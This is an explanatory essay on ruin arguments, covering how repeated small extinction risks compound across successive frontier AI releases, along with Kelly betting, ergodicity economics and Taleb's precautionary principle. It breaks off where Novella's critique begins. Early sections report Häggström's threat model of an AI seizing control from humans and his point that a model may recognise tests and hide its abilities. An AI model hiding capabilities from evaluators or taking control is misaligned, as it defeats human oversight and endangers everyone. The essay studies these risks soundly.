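# Ruin arguments: how repeated small extinction risks add up, and what follows for successive AI models

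## What a ruin argument claims

A ruin argument is an argument against accepting a small chance of an irreversible disaster, on the grounds that anyone who finds the chance acceptable once will find it acceptable again, and after enough repetitions the disaster is almost certain. Writers have used such arguments against genetically modified crops and, more recently, against the way companies develop artificial intelligence. In the AI version, the disaster is human extinction and the repeated act is the release of a frontier AI model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The strictest conclusion one could draw is that no frontier model may carry any extinction risk.

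In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) puts the AI version of the argument briefly, starting with an analogy. A passenger is riding in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had not yet released GPT-5 at the time of writing. Altman was also weighing a hoped-for benefit against the possibility of a far larger loss, in this case from an AI able and inclined to take control of the world from humans, and perhaps to kill everyone.

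Häggström concedes that the two cases differ in three ways. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The possible benefit and harm are both greater, since GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes and a catastrophe might kill eight billion people. And the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. The second is the weakest reason for restraint, because a bigger benefit favours going ahead. It supports restraint only if the possible harm has grown by more than the benefit.

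So far the argument has involved only one decision. Häggström introduces repetition using a number from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he proposed it. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%.

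Suppose, says Häggström, that Altman treats 2% as an acceptable risk for GPT-5. The same reasoning would then cover GPT-6 and GPT-7, and each new version of rival models such as Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The risks add up, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely to be extinct than alive. (At exactly 2% each, the odds tip at the thirty-fifth release.)

This warning is about how a company might use the number, and it largely doesn't apply to Aaronson's own position. He said he would accept the risk once, in exchange for an enormous benefit, and never said he would accept it again with every product launch. Some of his readers also mistook the 2% for his forecast. He corrected them in his next post and then gave a forecast. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction at about 2%, and the chance that it plays such a role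 in saving humanity at a similar or higher level. Unfortunately, his extinction forecast matches the earlier 2%, which was the risk he would tolerate rather than the risk he believes exists.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had brought repetition into this exchange before Häggström, in a reply to Aaronson called *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. The title refers to a rule from gambling and finance for how much to stake on a favourable bet. Alexander imagines a gambler with $1,000 who calls coin flips correctly 75% of the time, at double or nothing. Staking everything on every flip gives the highest average winnings, because the average grows by half each time. But one miss leaves the gambler with nothing, so the whole average comes from runs without a miss, and after five flips there is a 76% chance that he has lost everything. Under the Kelly rule, he would stake half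 his money on each flip. Alexander applies this to technology. If a society tries ten things like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well or badly, it ends up with a few accidents and a great deal of abundance. If it tries ten things like AI at the same odds, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. Alexander uses the even odds as an illustration, not an estimate.

### The terms, and where they come from

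*Ruin* is a permanent loss after which no further choices can be made. Here it means human extinction. An *exposure* is one occasion on which ruin could happen, such as the release of one model or the passing of one year. Häggström's historical example of an exposure is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the possibility and found it very unlikely, though they still thought further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test.

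*Per-release risk*, written *p*, is the probability that one release causes extinction, given that humanity has survived all the earlier ones. *Cumulative risk* is the probability that at least one exposure in a series causes ruin. With a per-release risk of 2%, the cumulative risk is 2% after one release and 3.96% after two. The second figure is slightly below 4% because the second release can cause extinction only if the first did not. Much of the disagreement about ruin arguments comes from confusing these two quantities. Häggström's imagined executive does this when he applies a risk limit meant for the whole course of AI development to a single product.

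The idea of ruin is much older than AI. Oscar Sheynin's *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018) credits Blaise Pascal with the first gambler's ruin problem, which Christiaan Huygens published in the seventeenth century as the fifth in a list of exercises. In Huygens's version, two players start with twelve points each, the loser of each round gives one to the winner, and the game ends when one player has none. Ruin theory, the mathematics of when an insurance company runs out of money, goes back to the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg in 1903. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) lists a good deal of current research in the field.

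In Mukhopadhyay's *A Conversation with Ulf Grenander*, the statistician Ulf Grenander explained the insurer's problem. An insurance company takes in premiums and interest on its reserve, and pays out claims. Its executives want to know the probability that it goes bankrupt, or that its reserve drops below some threshold, within a single year. Grenander said these probabilities should be small.

Extinction differs from an insurer's ruin in two ways. First, an insurer has a reserve that grows in good years and covers losses in bad ones. If its premiums exceed the claims it expects, it has some chance of never going bankrupt, however long it operates. Humanity has no comparable reserve against extinction, and a hundred safe releases would not reduce the harm if the next one went wrong. In this respect the AI case is harsher. Second, the level of risk people accept is different. Grenander wanted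 the probability of ruin to be small, and an insurer that insisted on zero could hardly sell a policy. A demand for zero risk of extinction therefore needs a justification from outside actuarial practice.

### The argument step by step

In full, and in its most demanding form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each release of a new frontier AI model carries some risk of causing human extinction.
2. Companies will go on releasing new models indefinitely.
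3. Extinction is permanent.
4. Therefore extinction is certain in the end.
5. Certain extinction is unacceptable.
6. Therefore no single release may carry any risk of extinction.

The first two premises are factual claims that people can dispute. To support the claim that each release carries some risk, Häggström argues partly that machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control are possible, perhaps soon, and that they may pursue goals alien to ours unless their makers prevent it. He also argues that safety testing is weak. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet in use, a model clever enough to recognise a test may hide what it can do, and testers must have access to the model before they know whether that access is safe.

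These are good reasons to doubt that a developer can certify a risk of zero, but they don't quite show that every release carries a new, independent risk. Before the 1945 test, for example, the physicists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere, so for them the risk was real. We now know that ignition was impossible, so a hundred such tests would have been no more likely to cause it than one. If "some risk" means only that nobody can exclude the possibility, it need not build up with each release in the way the argument requires.

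The claim that releases will continue indefinitely is a forecast about companies and governments. Taken literally, it is very strong, since regulation could end the series or technical progress could stall. The practical version of the argument doesn't require an endless series. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, a few dozen releases would make extinction more likely than not, and the major companies could together reach that number.

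The permanence of extinction is also a fact, almost by definition. It matters because a gambler who loses money can usually try to win it back later, but extinction leaves no chance to recover.

Certain extinction follows mathematically from the right premises, but the first premise as stated is slightly too weak. The risk per release has to stay above some fixed level, however low. If it shrinks quickly enough from one release to the next, the cumulative risk levels off below 100%, even over an endless series.

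The fifth premise is about values. Almost everyone would agree that certain extinction is unacceptable, but much depends on how far off "in the end" is. Häggström considers a risk of 10⁻³⁰ per release. At that rate, the total probability of extinction would reach 50% only after about 7 × 10²⁹ releases. Extinction would still be mathematically certain in the end, but that would give nobody a reason to act differently.

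The last step, from an unacceptable series to a ban on any risk in each single release, requires a further value judgement. A person could accept everything up to that point and choose another remedy, such as stopping after a certain number of releases or capping the cumulative risk. Häggström does not take the last step. He calls a risk of 10⁻³⁰ "hardly worth raising an eyebrow over", says that crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and puts his own limit far higher, without naming a figure. Alexander does not take it either. "It's not that you should never do this," he writes of betting everything, and he points out that the first vaccination must have carried some minute chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone. Others do defend a limit close to zero. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*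 (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014), for example, argues for treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

### Two claims that are easy to mistake for it

People who worry about AI often believe that the next model, or the one after it, is very dangerous. Häggström, for example, puts the current extinction risk from AI well into double-digit percentages and says that developers must show otherwise before they deploy. If he is right, that is reason enough to stop, even if the next release were the last one ever. The taxi passenger reasons the same way when he turns down a single jump.

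A ruin argument applies when the risk of one release is low enough to look tolerable, so it needs different evidence from a claim of immediate danger. If OpenAI could prove that its next model carried an extinction risk of one in ten thousand, it would largely answer the charge of immediate danger. A defender of the ruin argument could accept the proof and still ask how many more such models the company planned to release, since each would add to the total risk.

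The two are easily confused, as a remark by Stuart Russell shows. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the news agency AFP on 17 February 2026 that governments are letting private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he called "a total dereliction of duty". He was speaking at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and Courthouse News published the interview as *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*.

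Russell's complaint would be just as strong if somebody pulled the trigger once and then threw the gun away, even though Russian roulette suggests repetition, with the revolver going round the table. Russell gave no probability, but with one bullet in six chambers, a single pull carries a risk of about 17%. The pull is outrageous because the risk is that large and the person holding the gun has pointed it at other people.

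Other parts of the interview do bear on whether releases will continue. Russell believes that each of the leading chief executives would like to disarm but cannot do so "unilaterally", because investors would fire anyone who tried. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, also reports from the same remarks that competitors would quickly replace whoever stopped. This is a reason to expect more exposures, and someone who thought each exposure was nearly harmless could still accept it.

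The other claim is that extinction is infinitely bad. If it were, any nonzero probability of extinction would be an infinite expected loss, which would outweigh every finite benefit. Even a single release with a tiny risk would then be impermissible, no matter how few releases followed. Taleb and colleagues make both this claim and the argument from repetition, but neither depends on the other. A ruin argument can treat extinction as a finite loss, provided the loss is large enough that nobody should accept near-certain extinction.

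Häggström's calculations use finite losses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". If the count includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the average rises to ten billion. Häggström takes the first figure seriously but does not call a release forbidden on that basis alone, because decision theorists still dispute the method of multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses. He has come to think of future generations as "an impractical detour" in arguing about AI, since AI might kill everyone now alive.

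## The arithmetic of a fixed risk repeated

How bad extinction would be is a question of value, but how quickly a small risk of it builds up is a matter of arithmetic. Take a per-release risk of 1%. Humanity survives one release with probability 0.99 and two with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, and each further release multiplies the figure by 0.99 again. So if every exposure carries a risk *p*, the probability of surviving *n* exposures is

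(1 − *p*)ⁿ

and the cumulative risk is the remainder, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 exposures at 1%, survival comes to 36.6% and the cumulative risk to 63.4%.

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so the chance of surviving *n* exposures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is about 2.718. Survival therefore depends almost entirely on the product *np*. A hundred exposures at 1% are about as dangerous as a thousand at 0.1%. The chance of survival falls to one half when *np* reaches 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so ruin becomes more likely than not after about 0.693/*p* exposures. The approximation is less accurate for large risks. In Russian roulette, with the cylinder spun before every pull, it gives the fifth pull as the point where death becomes more likely than not, but the correct answer is the fourth.

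Let *W* be the average number of exposures until ruin. The player always uses one exposure, and with probability 1 − *p* he survives it and again faces an average wait of *W*. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*. At a risk of 1% per exposure, the average wait is 100 exposures, although the chance of ruin reaches 50% by the 69th. The average is longer because a few very long runs raise it.

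| Risk per exposure | Cumulative risk after 100 exposures | Ruin likelier than not after | Average wait | Ruin 99% likely after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 86.7% | 35 | 50 | 228 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 69 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 693 | 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | about 6,930 | 10,000 | about 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | about 693,000 | 1,000,000 | about 4,605,000 |

These are numbers of exposures, so the time they represent depends on how often people run the risk. A risk of 1 in 10,000 reaches even odds after roughly 6,900 years if people run it annually, and after 19 years if they run it daily. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, argues that we should judge such risks only by how much repeated exposure, at a given frequency, shortens the life expectancy of whatever we want to preserve.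 If a motorcycle ride carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, a single ride would hardly change the rider's life expectancy, but someone who rode daily and faced no other risk of death would last about 27 years on average.

### Certain in the end, unlikely for now

For any fixed *p* above zero, (1 − *p*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With enough exposures, humanity's chance of survival therefore falls below any level above zero, however low. Taleb and colleagues rely on this result, using a risk of 1 in 10,000 as their example.

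The theorem is correct, but it sets no limit on the number of exposures. A hundred exposures at 1 in a million carry a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. At ten exposures a year, the total would take more than 69,000 years to reach 50%. For any fixed number of exposures, a low enough risk per exposure keeps the total under whatever ceiling we choose. Taleb and colleagues' conclusion that we should treat any genuine risk of ruin as inevitable therefore depends on a very long series of exposures as well as a risk above zero.

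Taleb expects a long series of exposures because of how long humanity should last. "I have a finite shelf life; humanity should have an infinite duration," he wrote in a draft of *Skin in the Game*, which Kurt Cobb quotes in Resilience's *Ruin is forever (revisited)* (2018). A motorcyclist will die of something by the age of 100 or so, which limits how many rides he can take, but humanity has no such limit. This is a good reason to care about risks that would be negligible over one lifetime. However, the formula depends on how many times humanity takes a risk, which could be only two hundred times in a million years.

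### When the risks are not independent

The formula holds even when the exposures are not independent, because *p* is the risk from each exposure given survival of the earlier ones. Successive AI models are hardly independent, since one company's models have the same designers and much the same methods. But the probability of surviving two exposures always equals the probability of surviving the first times the probability of surviving the second given survival of the first. If the conditional risks differ, each exposure gets its own factor, so the product becomes (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), and so on.

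Putting an unconditional risk into the formula is a mistake. The fear in 1945 of igniting the atmosphere concerned a danger that was either present at the first test or not there at all. If such a danger has a 1% chance of being real, applying the formula to a hundred tests gives a cumulative risk of 63%, when the true figure is 1%. Few cases are this clear-cut, and it is harder to work out how much survival should lower an estimate of the risk.

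The cumulative risk also cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks. Extinction can happen only once, so the cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at the first exposure, plus the probability that it happens at the second, and so on. For it to happen at the tenth, humanity must survive the first nine exposures and then fail to survive the tenth. The probability of this is at most *p*₁₀, the risk of extinction at the tenth exposure if humanity reaches it, and the same reasoning applies to every other exposure.

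This bound holds whether or not the exposures are independent, and it is nearly exact for small totals. Five exposures at 2% add up to 10%, and the true cumulative risk is 9.6%. At 35 exposures, the sum is 70% and the true figure is 50.7%. The bound is useless from 50 exposures onwards, because the sum is then 100% or more.

The chances of survival multiply, and the resulting total risk is lower than the sum of the individual risks. Cobb gets this backwards in his Resilience article when he says that the probabilities of societal ruin are "not merely additive, but multiplicative", as if multiplying made matters worse than adding. Dangers can make one another worse, as when a war lets an epidemic spread. The conditional risk of the epidemic is then higher than in peacetime, and the higher figure is the one to add.

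### One gambler and a hundred gamblers

Taleb uses a casino to show how people come to underestimate repeated risks. Suppose a hundred people gamble for an evening and gambler number 28 loses everything, which has no effect on gambler number 29. By counting the money left at the end of the night, we can work out the casino's edge, and we might find that about 1% of gamblers go bust. Now suppose one man plans to gamble on a hundred successive days but goes bust on day 28, so he cannot play on any of the remaining days. Taleb calls the figure from the hundred gamblers an *ensemble probability* and the one that matters to the single gambler a *time probability*, and he thinks most of economics and social science confuses the two.

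If the risk is 1% a day, we would expect one of the hundred gamblers to go bust, while the man who returns a hundred times has a 63% chance of going bust. (A real gambler's risk would change each day with how much money he had left.) Humanity is like the man who keeps coming back, because there are no other humanities to carry on if ours fails. A 1% risk of extinction per exposure would therefore add up to a 63% risk over a hundred exposures.

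A crowd of gamblers could still give the right answer. If a hundred people each went to the casino for a hundred days, about 63 of them would go bust, which matches the risk the single gambler faces. The mistake in Taleb's example is using one day's results to judge a hundred-day plan.

### Peters's objection to economics

The physicist Ole Peters bases a broader criticism of economics on the difference between averaging over people and averaging over time. Roughly, a quantity is *ergodic* if its average over many people at one moment equals its average over one person's long history. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use a coin game to show that wealth is often not ergodic.

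A player starts with one dollar and stakes all his money on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases his money by half, and tails reduces it by 40%. Averaged over many players, the money grows by 5% a toss, because the midpoint of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a head and a tail together multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so anyone who plays long enough loses about 5% a toss. After a hundred tosses, the average holding is over $130, but the typical player has about half a cent. Roughly one player in seven is ahead, and a tiny number of them have fortunes large enough to account for the average.

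Peters and Gell-Mann quote a textbook in which Chernoff and Moses advise readers to repeat any game with a favourable expected value, on the grounds that their money is bound to increase in the end. A player who followed this advice in the coin game would almost certainly lose nearly everything.

Peters's remedy is to judge a gamble by how fast it makes wealth grow over time. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, call this approach "ergodicity economics" and start from the assumption that people maximise this growth rate. When gains and losses are proportional to wealth, the rule is equivalent to the Kelly rule, which Scott Alexander applied to technology. In the coin game, it tells the player to stake a quarter of his money on each toss, which makes his wealth grow by about 0.6% a toss in the long run. This solution isn't available for extinction,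 because nobody can stake only a quarter of humanity's survival. People can change only the risk per exposure and the number of exposures.

### The economists' reply

In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters argued that expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, makes "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) that it makes no such assumption. Under the theory, a person assigns each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it would be, called its *utility*, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. This works even for a single choice by a single person. The average can guide that choice even if nobody receives it, whether over time or across "parallel universes".

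The theory can also handle repetition. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, points out that people should value whatever they are choosing between, whether single gambles or whole sequences. For the man at the casino, "go every day for a hundred days" is one option, with a 63% chance of bankruptcy, and he can give bankruptcy whatever utility he thinks it deserves. Rao suspects that Peters's method does not distinguish a single toss of the coin from a commitment to two tosses, because it treats either one as repeated for ever. If he is right, using the method in a ruin argument would give the same result for the last release in a series as for a series with no end.

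Peters and Gell-Mann had already defended their approach on this point. They consider the idea of an isolated gamble ill-conceived, because every bet affects what a person can do afterwards (someone who loses his house can't bet it again). They make an exception for a coin toss after which the player will die whatever the result, and say their methods were not developed for it.

An ordinary version of expected utility already implies refusing the coin game. In *The Peters Paradox*, Farmer notes that a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would turn down Peters's sequence of bets. Such a person would refuse even the first toss, because the toss lowers the expected logarithm of their wealth.

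Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that when savings are divided between a risky and a safe asset, maximising growth gives the same answer as expected utility only for a person with logarithmic utility. More cautious people should hold less of the risky asset. If shares return six percentage points more than a safe account and have a volatility of 20%, everyone following the growth rule would borrow to put 150% of their wealth into shares, whereas under expected utility someone three times as risk-averse as the person with logarithmic utility would put in 50%. Toda concedes that this will not persuade anyone who already rejects expected utility, but it does show that the growth rule assumes a particular attitude to risk, which the people who follow it may not share.

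Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which following the growth rule would be a terrible choice. Someone has $10,000 and faces three rounds of one of two processes. Under process A, he loses 99.9% of his money in every round and finishes with a thousandth of a cent. Under process B, each round multiplies his money by ten, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it wipes out practically everything, so he has a better than 99.9% chance of finishing with $10 million. Almost anyone would choose B. But under the growth rule, he should choose A, because the wipe-out in B multiplies his money by a number so small (200,000 zeros after the decimal point, then a one) that it outweighs everything else in the average growth rate. Peters could fairly say that three rounds are too few for a long-run growth rate to mean much, but a ruin argument about a short series of releases would then have the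 same weakness.

Under the growth rule, no benefit can make up for a chance of losing everything, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and so is any average that includes it. Applying the rule to extinction assumes that extinction is infinitely bad, so the result doesn't prove that no risk of extinction is acceptable. The result is the same whether the risk is taken once or many times.

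Some economists think repetition should affect how we weigh a single gamble. Quiggin (2020), in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, says that people who repeatedly take rare extreme risks will very probably suffer the bad outcome eventually. He recalls using this kind of argument in the 1980s to support his alternative to expected utility, in which people give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes. That extra weight is a sensible rule of thumb for people who will face the same danger many times and can't keep count. But someone who has already calculated the risk of the whole series shouldn't add it, because that would count the repetition twice.

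The economists are right that expected utility can account for ruin, but maximizing it can still mean accepting a series of gambles that will probably end in ruin. Suppose a man values the rest of his life at 1,000 units and is offered a gamble with a 1% chance of death and a benefit worth 5 units if he lives. On average he would give up 10 units to gain about 5, so he should refuse even the first gamble. If the benefit is worth 20 units, he should accept. He should also accept a package of a hundred such gambles, which has an expected value of about 1,620 units against the 1,000 he has now, even though it has a 63% chance of killing him. This assumes that the hundredth benefit is worth as much to him as the first. If the benefits dwindle, he should take the early gambles and then stop.

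Anyone who believes that no series of benefits could compensate for extinction can assign extinction a far larger loss in the calculation. The first release will then also fail the test, unless its risk is extremely small. The argument from repetition is most useful against someone like the executive Häggström imagines, who checks each product against an "acceptable" 2% risk and never compares humanity's potential losses with its potential gains.

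## Fat tails and the precautionary principle for ruin

Calculating how a repeated risk adds up requires a value for *p*, which nobody has for most new technologies. If *p* is zero, or so low that ruin would take longer than the Earth will last, repetition is no reason to hold back. Taleb and his co-authors identify the activities where it is a reason without estimating *p* for each one. They ask whether an activity's harm could spread to the whole system, and whether a single event could outweigh all the others combined. If both answers are yes, they apply a strict version of the precautionary principle.

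Milder versions of that principle are common in environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and his co-authors go further. If people suspect that an action could severely harm the public at large, and there is no scientific near-certainty that it is safe, whoever proposes it must first prove that it is. To keep this from blocking everything, they treat precaution as decisive only where ruin is possible, and as one consideration among several elsewhere. For example, they think there was a good precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive, but that people could reasonably weigh it against other things.

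### Harm and ruin

Mathematicians call ruin an *absorbing barrier*. Once a process reaches such a barrier, it stops there, however well it might have gone afterwards. Taleb and colleagues point out that destroying the whole of humanity would be much more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because the survivors of a partial disaster still have a future. (They go on to treat the loss as infinite, which is a separate argument.)

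They also observe that harm to anything fragile grows faster than the shock that causes it. A fall from ten metres injures a person far more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. In their other example, small earthquakes only make a coffee cup on a table wobble, while one large earthquake would break it for good. Instruments record millions of earthquakes a year, so if each one damaged the cup in proportion to its size, the cup would soon fall apart.

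Small harms below the breaking point therefore don't add up, but repeated small chances of a large harm do. A cup can survive a million tremors undamaged and still eventually break if there is a small chance each year of an earthquake strong enough to destroy it.

### Thin tails and fat tails

Body weight is thin-tailed, while wealth is fat-tailed. No one weighs as much as ten average adults, so adding the heaviest person alive to a crowd of a thousand would hardly change its total weight. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Thin-tailed harm adds up from many events, none of which matters much by itself, whereas a single event can cause most of the total when harm is fat-tailed.

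Taleb and colleagues make this precise with a definition from probability theory. Take two independent draws, *X*₁ and *X*₂, from the same distribution of positive numbers. The distribution is *subexponential*, which is their dividing line for fat tails, if

P(*X*₁ + *X*₂ > *x*) / P(*X*₁ > *x*) → 2 as *x* grows.

The limit is 2 because either of the two draws could be the huge one. When the sum is extremely large, one draw is almost always extremely large and the other adds little. For example, if two strangers have a combined fortune of $100 million, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Body weight isn't fat-tailed, so two strangers who together weigh 300 kilograms probably weigh about 150 each.

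A fat-tailed quantity also has no typical large value. In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb explained this to the podcaster Joseph Walker by comparing people's ages with companies' sales. A newborn can expect about 80 years of life, but someone who has reached 100 can expect only about two more. Companies with sales above $10 million might average $15 million, and those above $100 million might average $150 million, with the average staying at 1.5 times the threshold however high the threshold is.

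Taleb counts pandemic deaths among the most extreme examples of fat tails, with a tail exponent of about a half. This means, roughly, that a pandemic a hundred times as deadly is only ten times as rare, up to the limit set by the world's population. A long record of modest outbreaks is therefore poor evidence that a vast one won't happen.

### How connections fatten the tail

Suppose there are 10,000 farms and each has a 1% chance of losing its crop in any year, independently of the others. About 100 farms will fail each year, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. The chance that all of them fail in a given year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose that all the farms plant the same variety, and that the only threat is a disease that has a 1% chance each year of killing it everywhere. The average is still 100 failures a year, but no farms fail in most years and all 10,000 fail in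 a year when the disease arrives.

Taleb and colleagues expect fat tails in connected systems mainly because the shocks in them aren't independent. Under the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent shocks, none of them dominant, stays close to its average, but the theorem fails when the shocks depend strongly on one another. They cite the Irish potato famine, when a whole country relied on nearly identical plants, and the financial crash of 2008. Banks had become increasingly dependent on one another through the late twentieth century, and two decades of calm had hidden how far one failure could spread.

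Contagion has a similar effect because cases multiply, so a modest error in the estimated growth rate leads to an enormous error in the predicted outcome. A disease that starts with one case and doubles every week produces about a million new cases in the twentieth week. If it triples every week, it produces about 3.5 billion, provided there are still enough people left to infect.

In nature, oceans, mountains and deserts stop most local disasters from spreading, and Taleb and his co-authors think this is why life has lasted. Transport, trade and communication have removed many of these barriers for humans. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that interdependence raises the probability of ruin "ultimately to the point of certainty". That is too strong, because connections also let people help one another, as when a region with a good harvest ships food to one without. A link adds to the danger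 only if it spreads harm more readily than help.

### The four quadrants

Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of exposure.

| | Local harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | I: safe | II: safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: the precautionary principle applies |

A slightly unhealthy food additive sold worldwide belongs in the second quadrant. It could cause extra heart attacks in every country, but a single day could never account for 99% of a year's heart attacks, so health officials would have time to notice the rise and withdraw the additive. A chemical plant that might destroy the town around it belongs in the third quadrant. Its worst accident could be far worse than all its previous accidents combined, but people elsewhere would survive and could learn from it. In the fourth quadrant, one event can be large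 enough to destroy the system and can reach all of it, so nobody would be left to recover.

Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis in the other three quadrants. In the fourth, the only strategy they accept is to avoid the action or change it until it can no longer cause ruin.

The compounding result depends only on *p* and the number of exposures, so it doesn't require fat tails. Anyone who keeps playing Russian roulette will eventually die, even though the losses have a very thin tail, with at most one death per pull.

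Fat tails help to identify the activities in which *p* is really above zero. Under a bell curve, every outcome has some probability, however far from the average, so a strict reading of the compounding result would rule out almost everything people do. Taleb and his co-authors avoid this by treating some risks as "practically of probability zero". Their evidence is that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years.

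So their test allows some risk. They admit that even nature carries some, since meteor impacts and volcanic eruptions have contributed to mass extinctions at intervals of millions of years. They also say that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ would not be very worrying, and Häggström dismissed a risk of the same order. Their example of an unsustainable risk is 1 in 10,000. They never say where in the 26 orders of magnitude between those figures a risk becomes "genuine". If everyone agreed that a technology's risk was 1 in a billion, the quadrants alone would not settle what to do.

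### Why doubt calls for caution

Taleb and colleagues argue that greater uncertainty about a risk of ruin strengthens the case for precaution, because it makes extreme outcomes more likely in both directions, and an extremely good outcome can't make up for one that ends everything. People often treat uncertainty about a danger as a reason to wait instead.

How much an unreliable forecast matters depends on the tail of the distribution. If outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin is 20 standard deviations from the forecast, its probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. If we then learn that the forecast is less reliable than we thought and double the standard deviation, the probability rises to about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, which is still negligible. But for a fat-tailed risk in which harms twice as large are a quarter as likely, doubling the scale of possible harms raises a 1 in 10,000 probability of ruin to 4 in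 10,000. Ruin then becomes more likely than not after about 1,730 exposures instead of 6,930.

Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that people who distrust climate models should want stronger action to cut emissions, because if the models are unreliable, the climate may turn out better or much worse than they predict. He thinks the decision is clear even without detailed models, since the benefit of continuing to pollute is fairly small and the possible harm has no obvious limit.

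This reasoning assumes that the central forecast is safe. If the central forecast is disaster, doubting it is a reason to think disaster less likely, because some of the outcomes it wrongly excluded are better. Someone confident that the next AI model will kill everyone should therefore become less worried on discovering how little anyone knows, while someone who expects the model to be harmless should become more worried.

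### Who has to prove what

A regulator can wait for evidence that an ordinary product is harmful and then withdraw it, but conclusive evidence of ruin comes too late. Taleb and colleagues argue that controlled tests can't solve this problem, because a complex environment presents far more combinations of conditions than any laboratory can reproduce. They also note that the people who propose a risky action usually profit from it, while everyone shares the loss. Executives at Monsanto, which sold genetically modified seeds, had reasons to care about the next quarter's earnings, and neither today's consumers nor their descendants should have to suffer for the executives' mistakes.

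For these reasons, Taleb and his co-authors put the burden of proof on the proposer. They think scientists can often establish whether harm could spread by studying how the parts of a system connect, even without knowing what the harm would be, so the proposer doesn't have to predict everything that could go wrong. A company could therefore meet the burden by building barriers that keep any failure local. If it can't, it needs a thoroughly validated analysis of the possible global harm. Taleb and his co-authors don't say what probability counts as "near-certainty", so a regulator would have to choose a number or leave it to judgement.

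They are also wary of countering an existing threat with new technology, since the technology may bring systemic risks of its own. They prefer to remove the source of the threat.

### GM crops and nuclear reactors

Genetically modified organisms (GMOs) are their main example of a fourth-quadrant activity. Modified plants can cross with wild relatives, and once the new genes are in the wild, nobody can remove them all. People are also widely exposed. By 2014, almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified, and corn goes into many processed foods as syrup, oil, starch and meal.

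Farmers have changed crops by selective breeding for thousands of years, and Taleb and colleagues accept this as safe. A breeder makes small changes in one place, and a bad variety dies out before it can spread. Taleb and colleagues call this "bottom-up" change, which they say produces thin tails, and they call genetic engineering "top-down". An engineer can move a gene from a fish into a tomato, a seed company can plant the result across a continent within a few seasons, and natural selection has no time to remove the mistakes. When farmers also plant a single crop over vast areas, an error affects the whole crop at once.

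They place nuclear power outside the principle when countries use it on a small scale. Scientists have studied radiation leaks, meltdowns and waste for a long time, and the harm from an accident is large but local. Taleb told Walker that a small reactor exploding in California would not affect Bogotá. Governments can therefore weigh the costs and benefits of each plant. But in large quantities, nuclear power might carry unseen systemic risks, and the principle would then apply.

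### Novella's objections

In *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (August 2014), Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and pseudoscience, reviews a version of the argument by Taleb and two co-authors. He calls the mathematics rigorous but finds the rule too absolute and the biology naive.

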